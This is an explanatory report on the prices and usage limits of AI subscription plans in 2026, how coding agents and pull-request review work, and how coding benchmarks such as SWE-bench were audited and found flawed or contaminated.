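# AI subscription plans and AI coding ability: prices, progress and effects on software development

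## How paid AI plans and coding agents work

An AI subscription plan lets one person use a company's AI models for a flat monthly fee. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began selling one in February 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed later that year. Early subscribers were mostly paying for a better chatbot. As of late 2026, these plans also cover coding agents, which are programs that write, run and correct software with little help from the user. Businesses and programmers can instead pay for the amount of text a model processes.

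### Models, tokens and context windows

In this field, a model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation using billions of numbers that its maker tuned on a vast amount of writing. Because code is also text, a model can continue a program the same way it continues an essay. In the industry, a "frontier model" is one of the most capable models available to the public at a given time.

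Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Input tokens go into the model and output tokens come out. Many models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate work that does not appear in the answer but still counts as output, so even a short reply can use many tokens. Users can often choose an effort level, which controls how much of this work the model does.

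Output costs more than input because a model processes a whole request at once but writes its answer one token at a time. A 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, and the company charges roughly five times as much for output as for input.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. On paid Claude plans, the newest models accept up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, while others accept up to 500,000 or 200,000 tokens. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software around it has to send the whole conversation again every time. When the window is nearly full, the software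 replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may leave out details from early in a long session.

### Paying by the month or by the token

A paid AI plan charges a fixed fee and limits how much a subscriber can use. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200, all including Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most subscribers have a five-hour allowance, which starts with their first message, and a separate weekly allowance, which renews at a fixed time. Chat and coding count toward the same limits. A subscriber who runs out can wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits to continue.

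How much work fits under the cap is harder to determine. Anthropic's price list gives ratios (Max allows five times the usage of Pro) but no token counts, and the company reserves the right to change the limits. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, the price page for its coding agent, listed a limit of between 15 and 80 messages to GPT-5.5 every five hours for subscribers to the $20 ChatGPT Plus plan. The range is wide because one message may ask for a small script and another may start a long session in a large codebase.

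Customers who pay by the token use an API, or application programming interface, which lets one program call another over the internet. The company charges for the tokens each call uses, at a price per million. Its servers can store their work on the start of a request and reuse it when the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. The company charges much less for these cached tokens.

Anthropic's *Pricing* describes a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them cached, and 15,000 output tokens. That example uses an older model, so the table calculates the cost of the same session with newer ones. The price of the top model comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

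| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Tokens for the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.18 |

Output makes up more than four fifths of the cost in every row. Real use is heavier than this example. Anthropic reports that companies paying by the token for Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, and that nine in ten users stay below $30 a day.

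Subscribers know their bill in advance but may use up their weekly allowance and have to stop work until it resets. API customers avoid that wait, but their monthly bill can be unexpectedly high. *Explaining vibe coding* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google added spending caps to its AI Studio in March 2026 after developers complained about their bills, which some said exceeded $70,000. Analysts compare the two arrangements by calculating a plan's API-equivalent value, which is what the usage it allows would cost at API prices.

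### One small job, from request to merge

Suppose a small company wants a password-reset page. A customer types in an email address, and the site sends a link for choosing a new password. The link should work once and expire soon. A developer opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the website's code and describes the page in a sentence or two.

A coding agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's Codex. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, notes on the project and the developer's request. The model then returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a command to run. The model cannot read or change files itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and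 sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final message.

For the reset page, the agent would use its first tool calls to search and read files, finding out where the login page is, how the site stores passwords and which service sends its email. It would then edit the code, perhaps adding a page, a function that creates the reset link and a column in the customer database. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the process as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the phases overlapping.

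Agents usually verify their work by running tests, which are short pieces of code that run other code and check the result. One test for this page might create a link, set the clock forward by two hours and confirm that the link no longer works. If the agent's first version lacks the expiry check, the test fails, the harness sends the error message to the model, the model corrects the code and the harness runs the tests again. An agent can repeat this process many times without a person if the tests are good, but poor tests give it much less information for correcting its mistakes.

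The developer can control how much the agent does without approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness waits for approval before every file edit and command. In auto mode, usually the default in recent versions, a separate classifier screens most actions and blocks risky ones. The harness also saves each file before changing it, so the developer can undo edits. It cannot undo a command's effects on a live database or someone else's server.

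Each pass through the loop sends the whole conversation so far as a new request, so long sessions use up a plan's limits quickly. Suppose each request adds 2,000 tokens. After 40 requests the conversation is only 80,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 1.64 million. Doubling the number of requests would almost quadruple the tokens sent. At the Fable 5.2 price, the input for those 40 requests would cost about $13 without caching and about $1 with it, excluding the surcharge for storing tokens in the cache. Subscribers don't see these costs, but the same requests count against their limits. Anthropic estimates that a team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when its members work in planning mode.

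The loop ends when the model's output signals that the job is complete or that the model needs more information. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the result at that point only as something the model "believes works". Work on a personal project may end there, but a team normally has another stage.

That stage is the pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared codebase. GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code, describes the process in *About pull requests*. The author makes the changes on a branch, a separate copy of the project, and opens the pull request. Automated checks then rerun the tests and may scan the code for security faults, while colleagues read the changed lines, which is called code review. Reviewers can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Once the required reviews and checks are complete, someone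 merges the branch and the changes become part of the product.

Review can catch problems that the tests don't cover. For example, the new page might answer "no such account" whenever a visitor enters an unknown address. Every test would pass, but a stranger could find out who the company's customers are by typing in addresses. A reviewer who has seen this mistake before would request a change. A developer can also assign a written task to GitHub's own agent, which plans the work, opens the pull request, writes the code, runs the tests and asks for a review. It then revises the code in response to comments until a person approves it.

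### From completing lines to running whole jobs

AI coding tools developed in three stages. From 2021, GitHub's Copilot suggested the rest of a line or function as the programmer typed, based mostly on the open file. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, programmers could describe a problem in chat, copy the answer into their own files, run it and paste back the error message, doing by hand what a harness now does. Agents automated those steps and came into wide use in 2025, once companies let models change files and run commands directly. Claude Code had 115,000 users by July of that year, according to Rijo, who also cites an early 2026 survey of 99 professional developers in which 58 named Claude Code, 53 Copilot and 51 the code editor Cursor. The sample is small, and because Copilot and Cursor also complete lines, the survey is better evidence of which tools developers used than of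 how much they let agents work alone.

### Three questions with separate answers

There are three separate questions about coding agents: how much coding ability a fixed monthly fee buys and how fast that amount is growing, whether the gain changes the way developers work, and when a team could release an agent's code without reviewing it. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

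The value of a subscription depends on how good the models are and on what the seller includes in the plan. Anthropic's API price for Fable 5.2 is a fifth lower than for Fable 5.1. The score on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks), rose from 32.4% to 49.1% between the two models, so API customers get more ability per dollar. Subscribers benefit from the better model at once if their plan includes it, but they benefit from the lower price only if Anthropic also loosens the usage limits.

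Writing code is only part of a developer's work. A feature might take ten hours, with four spent writing and fixing code and six spent finding out what the customer needs, waiting for decisions, reviewing and releasing. An agent that eliminated the four hours of coding would leave six, or seven if reviewers needed an extra hour to understand code that none of their colleagues wrote. A large gain in coding ability can therefore produce only a modest gain for the team, at least until the team reorganises the rest of the work.

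Whether developers can safely stop reviewing an agent's code depends on how reliable the agent is, and the usual measures of ability set a low bar for reliability. Researchers often express a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Vibe coding, which means accepting generated code without reading it, requires a much higher success rate if anything important depends on the result. If an agent builds an application in 200 separate changes, each with a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all 200 are sound is about 13% (0.99 to the power of 200). At 99.9% per change, it is about 82%. This calculation is too pessimistic where later tests catch earlier faults, and it treats all faults as equally bad. A password-reset page with a 99.9% success rate might fail to load for one visitor in a thousand, which is a nuisance,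 or let one stranger in a thousand into somebody else's account, which is a security breach.

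## What the $20, $100 and $200 plans cost and include

For almost two years, nearly everyone who paid for an AI plan paid about $20 a month. OpenAI set that price with ChatGPT Plus in February 2023, Anthropic matched it with Claude Pro that September, and neither company has changed it. The more expensive plans came later, for people who kept reaching the usage limits on the $20 ones.

### How one price became a ladder

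In December 2024 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus. Anthropic followed in April 2025 with Max. Techyes' *Anthropic launches a $200 per month tier for 'power users'* reported that subscribers could pay $100 a month for five times the usage of Claude Pro or $200 for twenty times. In May 2025 Google launched its top plan, AI Ultra, at about $250 a month.

The three companies then converged on plans at about $100 and $200. In April 2026 OpenAI added a $100 version of Pro. According to the terms quoted in a thread on its user forum, *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, this version has five times the limits of Plus, and the $200 version has twenty times. By June, Google had split Ultra into plans at $99.99 and $199.99, with five and twenty times the usage of its $20 plan, according to eWeek's *AI Pricing Cheat Sheet* (2026). In September OpenAI added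 a $500 plan that includes its fastest service.

Cheaper plans appeared too, though they offer little to programmers. ChatGPT Go costs $8 and shows advertisements in some countries. Google AI Plus cost $4.99 in June and mainly adds help in Gmail and Google Docs.

The table shows the ladder as it stands in early December 2026, with the date of the latest price found for each plan.

| Plan | Monthly price | Price as of | What a programmer gets |
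|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Oct 2026 | A light model only, in the Codex desktop app |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Sept 2026 | Codex with the top models, under a five-hour limit |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | Nov 2026 | More usage than Plus and no five-hour limit |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | Nov 2026 | More usage again, plus very fast responses from one mid-sized model |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | Nov 2026 | The most usage, plus very fast responses from a top model |
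| Claude Pro | $20 | Nov 2026 | Claude Code; the top model, Fable, only for extra money |
| Claude Max | $100 | Nov 2026 | Five times Pro's usage; Fable for up to half the weekly limit |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Nov 2026 | Ten times Pro's weekly usage; Fable on the same terms as Max |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | June 2026 | Google's main model and its coding agent, Jules |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | June 2026 | Five or twenty times the usage of Google AI Pro |
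| Cursor Ultra | $200 | June 2025 | Twenty times the usage of Cursor Pro at launch |
| GitHub Copilot Pro | $10 | June 2025 | Code completion and a monthly quota of requests to better models |

Anthropic's $100 plan has five times the weekly allowance of its $20 plan, and its $200 plan has ten times, so subscribers get no volume discount for moving up. The larger plans are attractive for their extras. Max includes $100 a month in API credits and Ultra includes $200, equal to the price of each plan, for customers who also build their own software on Anthropic's models.

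The most important extra is Fable, Anthropic's best model. Claude Pro subscribers can use it only by buying usage credits on top of the $20. Max and Ultra include it, but subscribers can spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it. That limit equals two and a half times Pro's entire weekly allowance on Max, and five times on Ultra. Anyone who wants to code with Fable every day therefore needs the $100 or $200 plan, unless they are willing to pay by the token.

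OpenAI, by contrast, lets Plus subscribers use GPT-6 Astra, a top model, in Codex at no extra charge, but they can't do much with it before reaching the limit.

### Coding-only plans and the move to credits

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, charges a flat fee but buys much of its computing from other companies. When it launched its $200 Ultra plan in June 2025, it credited long-term agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for making the plan possible. At the same time, it loosened its $20 plan to what it called an unlimited model with rate limits.

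Cursor now gives each plan a pool of usage and deducts from it at a listed price per token, so subscribers are in effect prepaying for tokens. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), which tracks coding plans, lists one model added to Cursor's three paid plans in September 2026 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

GitHub's Copilot went on sale in 2022 at $10 a month for unlimited line completions. In June 2025 GitHub set a monthly quota on requests to the more capable models, 300 on the $10 plan, and began charging four cents for each extra request.

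OpenAI and Anthropic also sell credits, but only for usage beyond the plan's allowance. *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'* (최, 2026) compares this to a mobile phone contract that includes a certain amount of data and lets the customer buy more. Buying credits does not make the normal allowance renew sooner. Claude subscribers pay the standard API price for the extra usage.

### How the limits work

Subscribers see their allowance as a percentage on a meter. Where a plan has both a five-hour and a weekly limit, OpenAI requires subscribers to have some of each left. Heavy work can use up the five-hour allowance in forty minutes while most of the weekly allowance remains. Subscribers who have used up their weekly allowance can't use a new five-hour window.

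How long a plan's usage allowance lasts depends mostly on the choice of model. OpenAI estimates that a five-hour window on Plus covers 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 to the mid-sized GPT-6.1 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, its light model. That is about seventy times as many messages on Luna as on Astra. Anyone who uses Astra for everything, including small edits that Luna could handle, will reach the limit quickly.

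OpenAI's Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the normal rate, and its Ultrafast mode uses it at eight times that rate with GPT-6 Astra. Higher reasoning effort also uses more of the allowance, but a smaller model at high effort is not always the more economical choice, because OpenAI advises that Astra at low effort can outperform the smaller Sol at high effort. If Codex spends an hour on a bug and doesn't fix it, that hour still counts against the allowance.

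Besides credits, OpenAI sells some subscribers an instant reset, which refills both windows at once and starts a new week from the next request.

### Limits cut and restored in 2026

Providers often changed their plans' usage allowances in 2026 but hardly changed the fees. TokenPlans logged 112 events at 31 providers between 2 August and 20 September, though some were corrections to its own records.

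Anthropic mostly loosened its limits. In May, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped lowering them at busy times of day (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). Google tightened limits for some customers. Ultra subscribers reported on Google's developer forum that they now had to wait days for Claude models in Antigravity, Google's coding tool (*Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*). One then reported that Google had changed the plan's description from "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits".

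The biggest dispute was over OpenAI's $200 plan. On 10 September, a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to the plan. It reopened sign-ups on 29 September with half the previous usage allowance, which covers both Codex and Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. OpenAI launched its $500 plan the same day (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). It said the lower allowance on the $200 plan reflected "our increasingly efficient models" and let existing subscribers keep the old one for a month.

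Their complaints led OpenAI to cancel the cut on 29 October, the last day of the grace period, before it affected them. OpenAI also announced that it was doubling usage on all three Pro plans, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* shows that only the $100 and $500 plans got twice their previous allowance. The $200 plan's allowance was doubled from the halved level, which returned it to what it had been in early September. Plus subscribers got no increase.

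Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer publishes usage multiples for these plans, so this is a rough guess based on the old ones. If the $100 plan went from five to ten times Plus's usage, and the $200 plan is back at twenty times, both now give twice as much usage per dollar as Plus. Moving from the $20 plan to the $100 plan would then be a much better deal at OpenAI than at Anthropic, relative to each company's $20 plan.

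In late November the limits tightened again, although OpenAI had not announced a cut. It told customers by email that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, points out that subscribers now reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that the email gave no figures. Subscribers could not check how large the error was.

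### Did Claude's "20x" plan become a "10x" plan?

On 30 October 2026 Anthropic renamed its $100 plan from Max 5x to Max and its $200 plan from Max 20x to Ultra. Anthropic now lists Ultra with ten times the weekly usage of Pro, which can look like a halving because the plan used to be called Max 20x.

The "20x" figure referred to a single five-hour window, and the weekly allowance was already ten times Pro's before Claude dropped the five-hour cap, according to 梦瑶's *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) also reports that weekly allowances stayed the same.

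Older figures are consistent with this. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025, it estimated them in hours of Sonnet 4, then one of its mid-range models. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, listed the estimates as 40 to 80 hours on Pro, 140 to 280 on Max 5x and 240 to 480 on Max 20x. Max 20x therefore offered six times as much weekly use as Pro, and Max 5x three and a half times as much. The multiples are now ten for Max 20x and five for Max 5x. Hours are a rough unit, since a user who runs several agents uses them up faster, but there is no sign here that the $200 plan shrank relative to Pro.

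Ultra subscribers whose accounts Anthropic has verified no longer have a five-hour limit, so they can use the whole week's allowance in two days. The people with a fair complaint are those who signed up in 2025 believing that "20x" described the total allowance.

### What an allowance is worth at API prices

The API-equivalent value of a single session is easy to calculate. In the 40-request session from the previous section, 80,000 input tokens are new and 1.56 million are repeats that the server can read from its cache. If the model also writes 500 tokens per request, it produces 20,000 output tokens in total.

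OpenAI charges $10 per million new input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $1 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The cost is 0.08 × $10 + 1.56 × $1 + 0.02 × $50, or $3.36. The table shows the same calculation for two other models. It uses OpenAI's rate card for large customers for Luna and leaves out Anthropic's surcharge for storing tokens in the cache.

| | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna |
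|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 80,000 | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.008 |
| Cached input | 1,560,000 | $1.56 | $0.31 | $0.016 |
| Output | 20,000 | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.010 |
| Whole session | | $3.36 | $1.75 | $0.034 |

A Plus subscriber who runs six such sessions with Astra in a month uses more than $20 worth of tokens. Most working programmers would use that much in the first week.

FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) estimates how much a full week of Codex usage would cost at API prices, using the meter reading that Codex logs with every request. It divides the API price of a batch of requests by the percentage points of the weekly limit they used, then multiplies by 100. Across 27 weekly windows on Plus since August, the median full week was worth $67, or roughly twenty of the Astra sessions above. That comes to about $290 a month on a $20 plan.

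The firm also projected about $1,340 a week, or some $5,800 a month, for the $200 plan. That assumes the plan's weekly allowance is twenty times that of Plus, as its five-hour allowance was. The same assumption would have been badly wrong for Claude in 2025, and FinOps LLM warns that it might not hold. The firm sells advice on AI spending, so it has some interest in the subject looking complicated.

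The best-known estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI companies. In June 2026 it calculated that a subscriber could use about $8,000 worth of tokens in a month on a $200 Claude plan, forty times the fee. Caswell's *'The math doesn't work'* (2026) brought the study to a wider audience as evidence that heavy users get an enormous discount. At the current Fable 5.2 price, $8,000 would pay for about 4,600 of the sessions in the table, or 150 a day. A subscriber could only use that much by running several agents at once for most of the day and night.

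The firm's later *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) explains how it gets such numbers. It treats each plan as a hidden budget of credits, from which each kind of token deducts a certain amount. To find those amounts, the firm repeatedly sends a prompt that uses as much as possible of one kind of token, such as output, and as little as possible of the others, then checks how far the meter has moved. Repeating this for every plan, model and kind of token lets the firm convert meter readings into API prices.

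Their main finding from this is that a plan has no single dollar value. The credits a model uses up are not in proportion to its API price, so the value depends on the plan, the model and the kind of work together. OpenAI's own message estimates show the effect in miniature. Luna's API price is a hundredth of Astra's, but a Plus window covers only about seventy times as many Luna messages. If the messages were the same size, a subscriber who used only Luna would get about a third less API-equivalent value from the same plan than one who used only Astra. (They would also get a great many more messages, which may be what they wanted.)

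The API prices used to value the plans also change. At OpenAI's listed rates, the session in the table would cost $2.06 on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. When a company cuts its API prices, the calculated value of its plans falls, even if subscribers can do as much work as before.

This means the October comparison's headline finding, that Claude plans offer more than five times the value of OpenAI's, may not hold in December. SemiAnalysis published it on 5 October, six days after OpenAI halved the allowance for new $200 subscribers and three and a half weeks before OpenAI reversed that cut and doubled the $100 plan's allowance. If SemiAnalysis measured the lower allowance, and nothing else changed, the reversal would have brought the gap closer to two and a half times. OpenAI's November correction to its meter would then have widened it again by an unknown amount.

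SemiAnalysis also sells this data. Only customers of its financial model of the AI industry can see the daily measurements, which the October article partly advertises, so outsiders can't check most of the results. This is no reason to think the measurements are wrong, and a patient subscriber could repeat the method.

### Why companies sell usage so cheaply

The simplest reason is that most subscribers don't use all the capacity they pay for. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5% of users. A plan that could cost the company thousands of dollars for one customer may cost it very little for another.

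People who pay per token also use far less than these ceilings on average. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at about $100 to $200 per developer per month, and Anthropic puts Claude Code's at $150 to $250. A developer with average use would save little or nothing by buying a $200 plan, although people tend to use more of something once it is prepaid.

Megalaa and colleagues stress competition, describing subscriptions as a way to win customers. They partly attribute a recent surge in Codex use to OpenAI's habit of granting free resets, and say the resulting goodwill has several times forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts to its own plans. OpenAI's retreat in October fits this account. Programmers can switch coding agents in an afternoon, and many influence what their employers buy.

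SemiAnalysis estimates that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing it uses to serve customers. If those figures are right, Anthropic earns about a sixth as much per unit of computing from subscribers as from its other customers (10/40 = 0.25, compared with 90/60 = 1.5). The average subscriber therefore gets roughly a sixfold discount, far less than the fortyfold discount that the heaviest possible user could get.

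It is less clear whether to call this a subsidy, because API prices include a profit margin that neither company breaks down by model. At a sixfold discount, Anthropic makes a little money on the average subscriber if a dollar of API usage costs it 15 cents to provide, but loses money if it costs 40 cents. A subscriber who really did use $8,000 worth of tokens for $200 would be profitable only if that cost were under 2.5 cents, which is hard to believe.

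There is a further complication, which I think is the strongest reason to take the word "subsidy" seriously.

When computing capacity is short, the margin leaves out the income that the company could have earned by selling the capacity subscribers use to API customers at full price. That lost income may be much closer to the API price than to the cost of running the machines. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on the day it announced that it had secured more computing capacity from SpaceX, which suggests that capacity had been a real constraint.

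## What coding benchmarks measure and how scores have risen

Most claims about how fast AI is improving at coding rest on benchmark scores, and for two years the most important benchmark was SWE-bench. The best model solved about 2% of its tasks in 2023 and about 95% of those in a cleaned-up version in June 2026. Models did get much better in that time, but leaked answers and faulty tests make the latest gains less reliable. Even a score without those problems overstates how much of a model's code a real project would accept.

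### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features by opening "issues". According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it.

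One task comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user had noticed that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked each name against a pattern ending in `$`, which matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break. The developers fixed this just by replacing `$` with the stricter `\Z` in two places.

Grading a model on such a task takes four steps.

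1. The tester restores the project's code to its state just before the fix and gives it to the model with the text of the issue.
2. The model works as a coding agent until it submits its changes.
3. The tester runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. In the Django case, such a test could submit a name with a line break and check that Django rejects it. Others passed before the fix and should still pass, which catches changes that break something else.
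4. The model solves the task if every test passes. There is no partial credit, and nobody reads the code.

The score is the percentage of tasks solved, which depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research institute blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix, so that the model can't look up the answer. Scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness (the software that runs the model) and raised its token limits in February 2026. Companies choose their own harnesses and sometimes leave out tasks that won't run on their machines. For example, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A gap of a point or two between two companies' scores therefore means very little.

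### From 2% to 95%

In the 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench, the best model, Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the issues. Some of the difficulty came from flaws in the benchmark. Many issue descriptions were too vague to have one right answer, and some tests rejected correct fixes or failed because of the machine they ran on. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three checking each one, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became the standard version (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

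The table shows how the best scores on Verified rose. CodingFleet, a website that reviews coding models, collected most of the Claude scores from company announcements. The Fable 5 figure comes from a comparison in R&D World (2026).

| Model | Released | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% |
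| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% |

By June, top scores were close to the benchmark's maximum. Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic reserves for selected partners, scored 95.5%, solving two or three more tasks than Fable 5.

### Why Verified stopped being informative

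In February 2026, when the record was 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other companies to do the same. It had investigated why progress had slowed and found two problems.

One was that many of the remaining tasks were unfair. OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one task was to add support for type hints to the code-checking tool Pylint, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. A correct fix that used a different name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features outside the description, usually because the original pull request had fixed several issues at once.

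These flaws put a rough limit on how high a model could fairly score. If 59.4% of the 138 problems are faulty, that is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and a model that failed them all could score at most 84%. Fable 5 later scored 95%, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Perhaps it guessed what the tests wanted from the surrounding code, or the flaws were less serious than the engineers thought. It may also have already seen the answers.

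OpenAI also complained that answers had leaked into the models' training data. The 12 projects are public, and companies train models on public code. To measure the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out details they could only have memorised. All three had memorised some of the answers. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix, including the exact pattern and line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from another project's code.

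A model can solve a badly described task if it remembers the missing details. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the release notes for a later version of Django.

Anthropic led the benchmark when OpenAI abandoned it, which is a reason to check OpenAI's argument carefully. But OpenAI published the prompts and the answers, and its own model was among those that had memorised solutions. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified tasks were flawed, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its site.

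### SWE-bench Pro lasted a few months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and they come from private codebases as well as public ones. OpenAI's leak test found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

At first, SWE-bench Pro separated the models much better than SWE-bench Verified did. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored about 80% on Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, while their Verified scores were only six points apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists Pro scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

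The top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers examined each one and judged 249 to be broken, about a third of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

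The faults in Pro can lower or raise scores. Strict tests reject good fixes, as in Verified, but the engineers also found that in 9.4% of all tasks the main problem was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Adding a few points to a Pro score therefore can't correct it. OpenAI attributes the faults to taking tasks from pull requests, where developers write tests to check their own change, not to recognise every other correct solution. It now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch.

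### Would a real project accept the code?

Even a sound test only shows that the code works. Project maintainers, who decide which changes are accepted, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

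METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Most of the pull requests had passed the hidden tests, and METR added 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good code. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted each one or requested changes, and gave a main reason.

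The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The average acceptance rate across the five models was 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. On these figures, a model that scores 60% would get roughly 30 of every 100 fixes merged at the first attempt.

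METR sorted the rejections into poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to solve the problem, though a few had no documented reason. Poor quality is the mildest complaint and covers code that is too long or ignores the project's style. Failure to solve the problem is more worrying, because the hidden tests were supposed to catch it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing fixes didn't do what the issue asked. Later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models.

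METR also examined whether the gap between test scores and acceptance was growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, which is too noisy to support a conclusion.

Several facts count in the benchmark's favour. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, but in practice both human contributors and agents can revise a pull request after reviewers comment on it. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the complaints about style. Its reviewers also rejected nearly a third of human work that the projects had already accepted, so some of the rejections must be a matter of taste. They were lenient in one respect, though, because METR told them not to mind that the AI fixes came without new tests. The newest model in the study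 was also more than a year old by December 2026.

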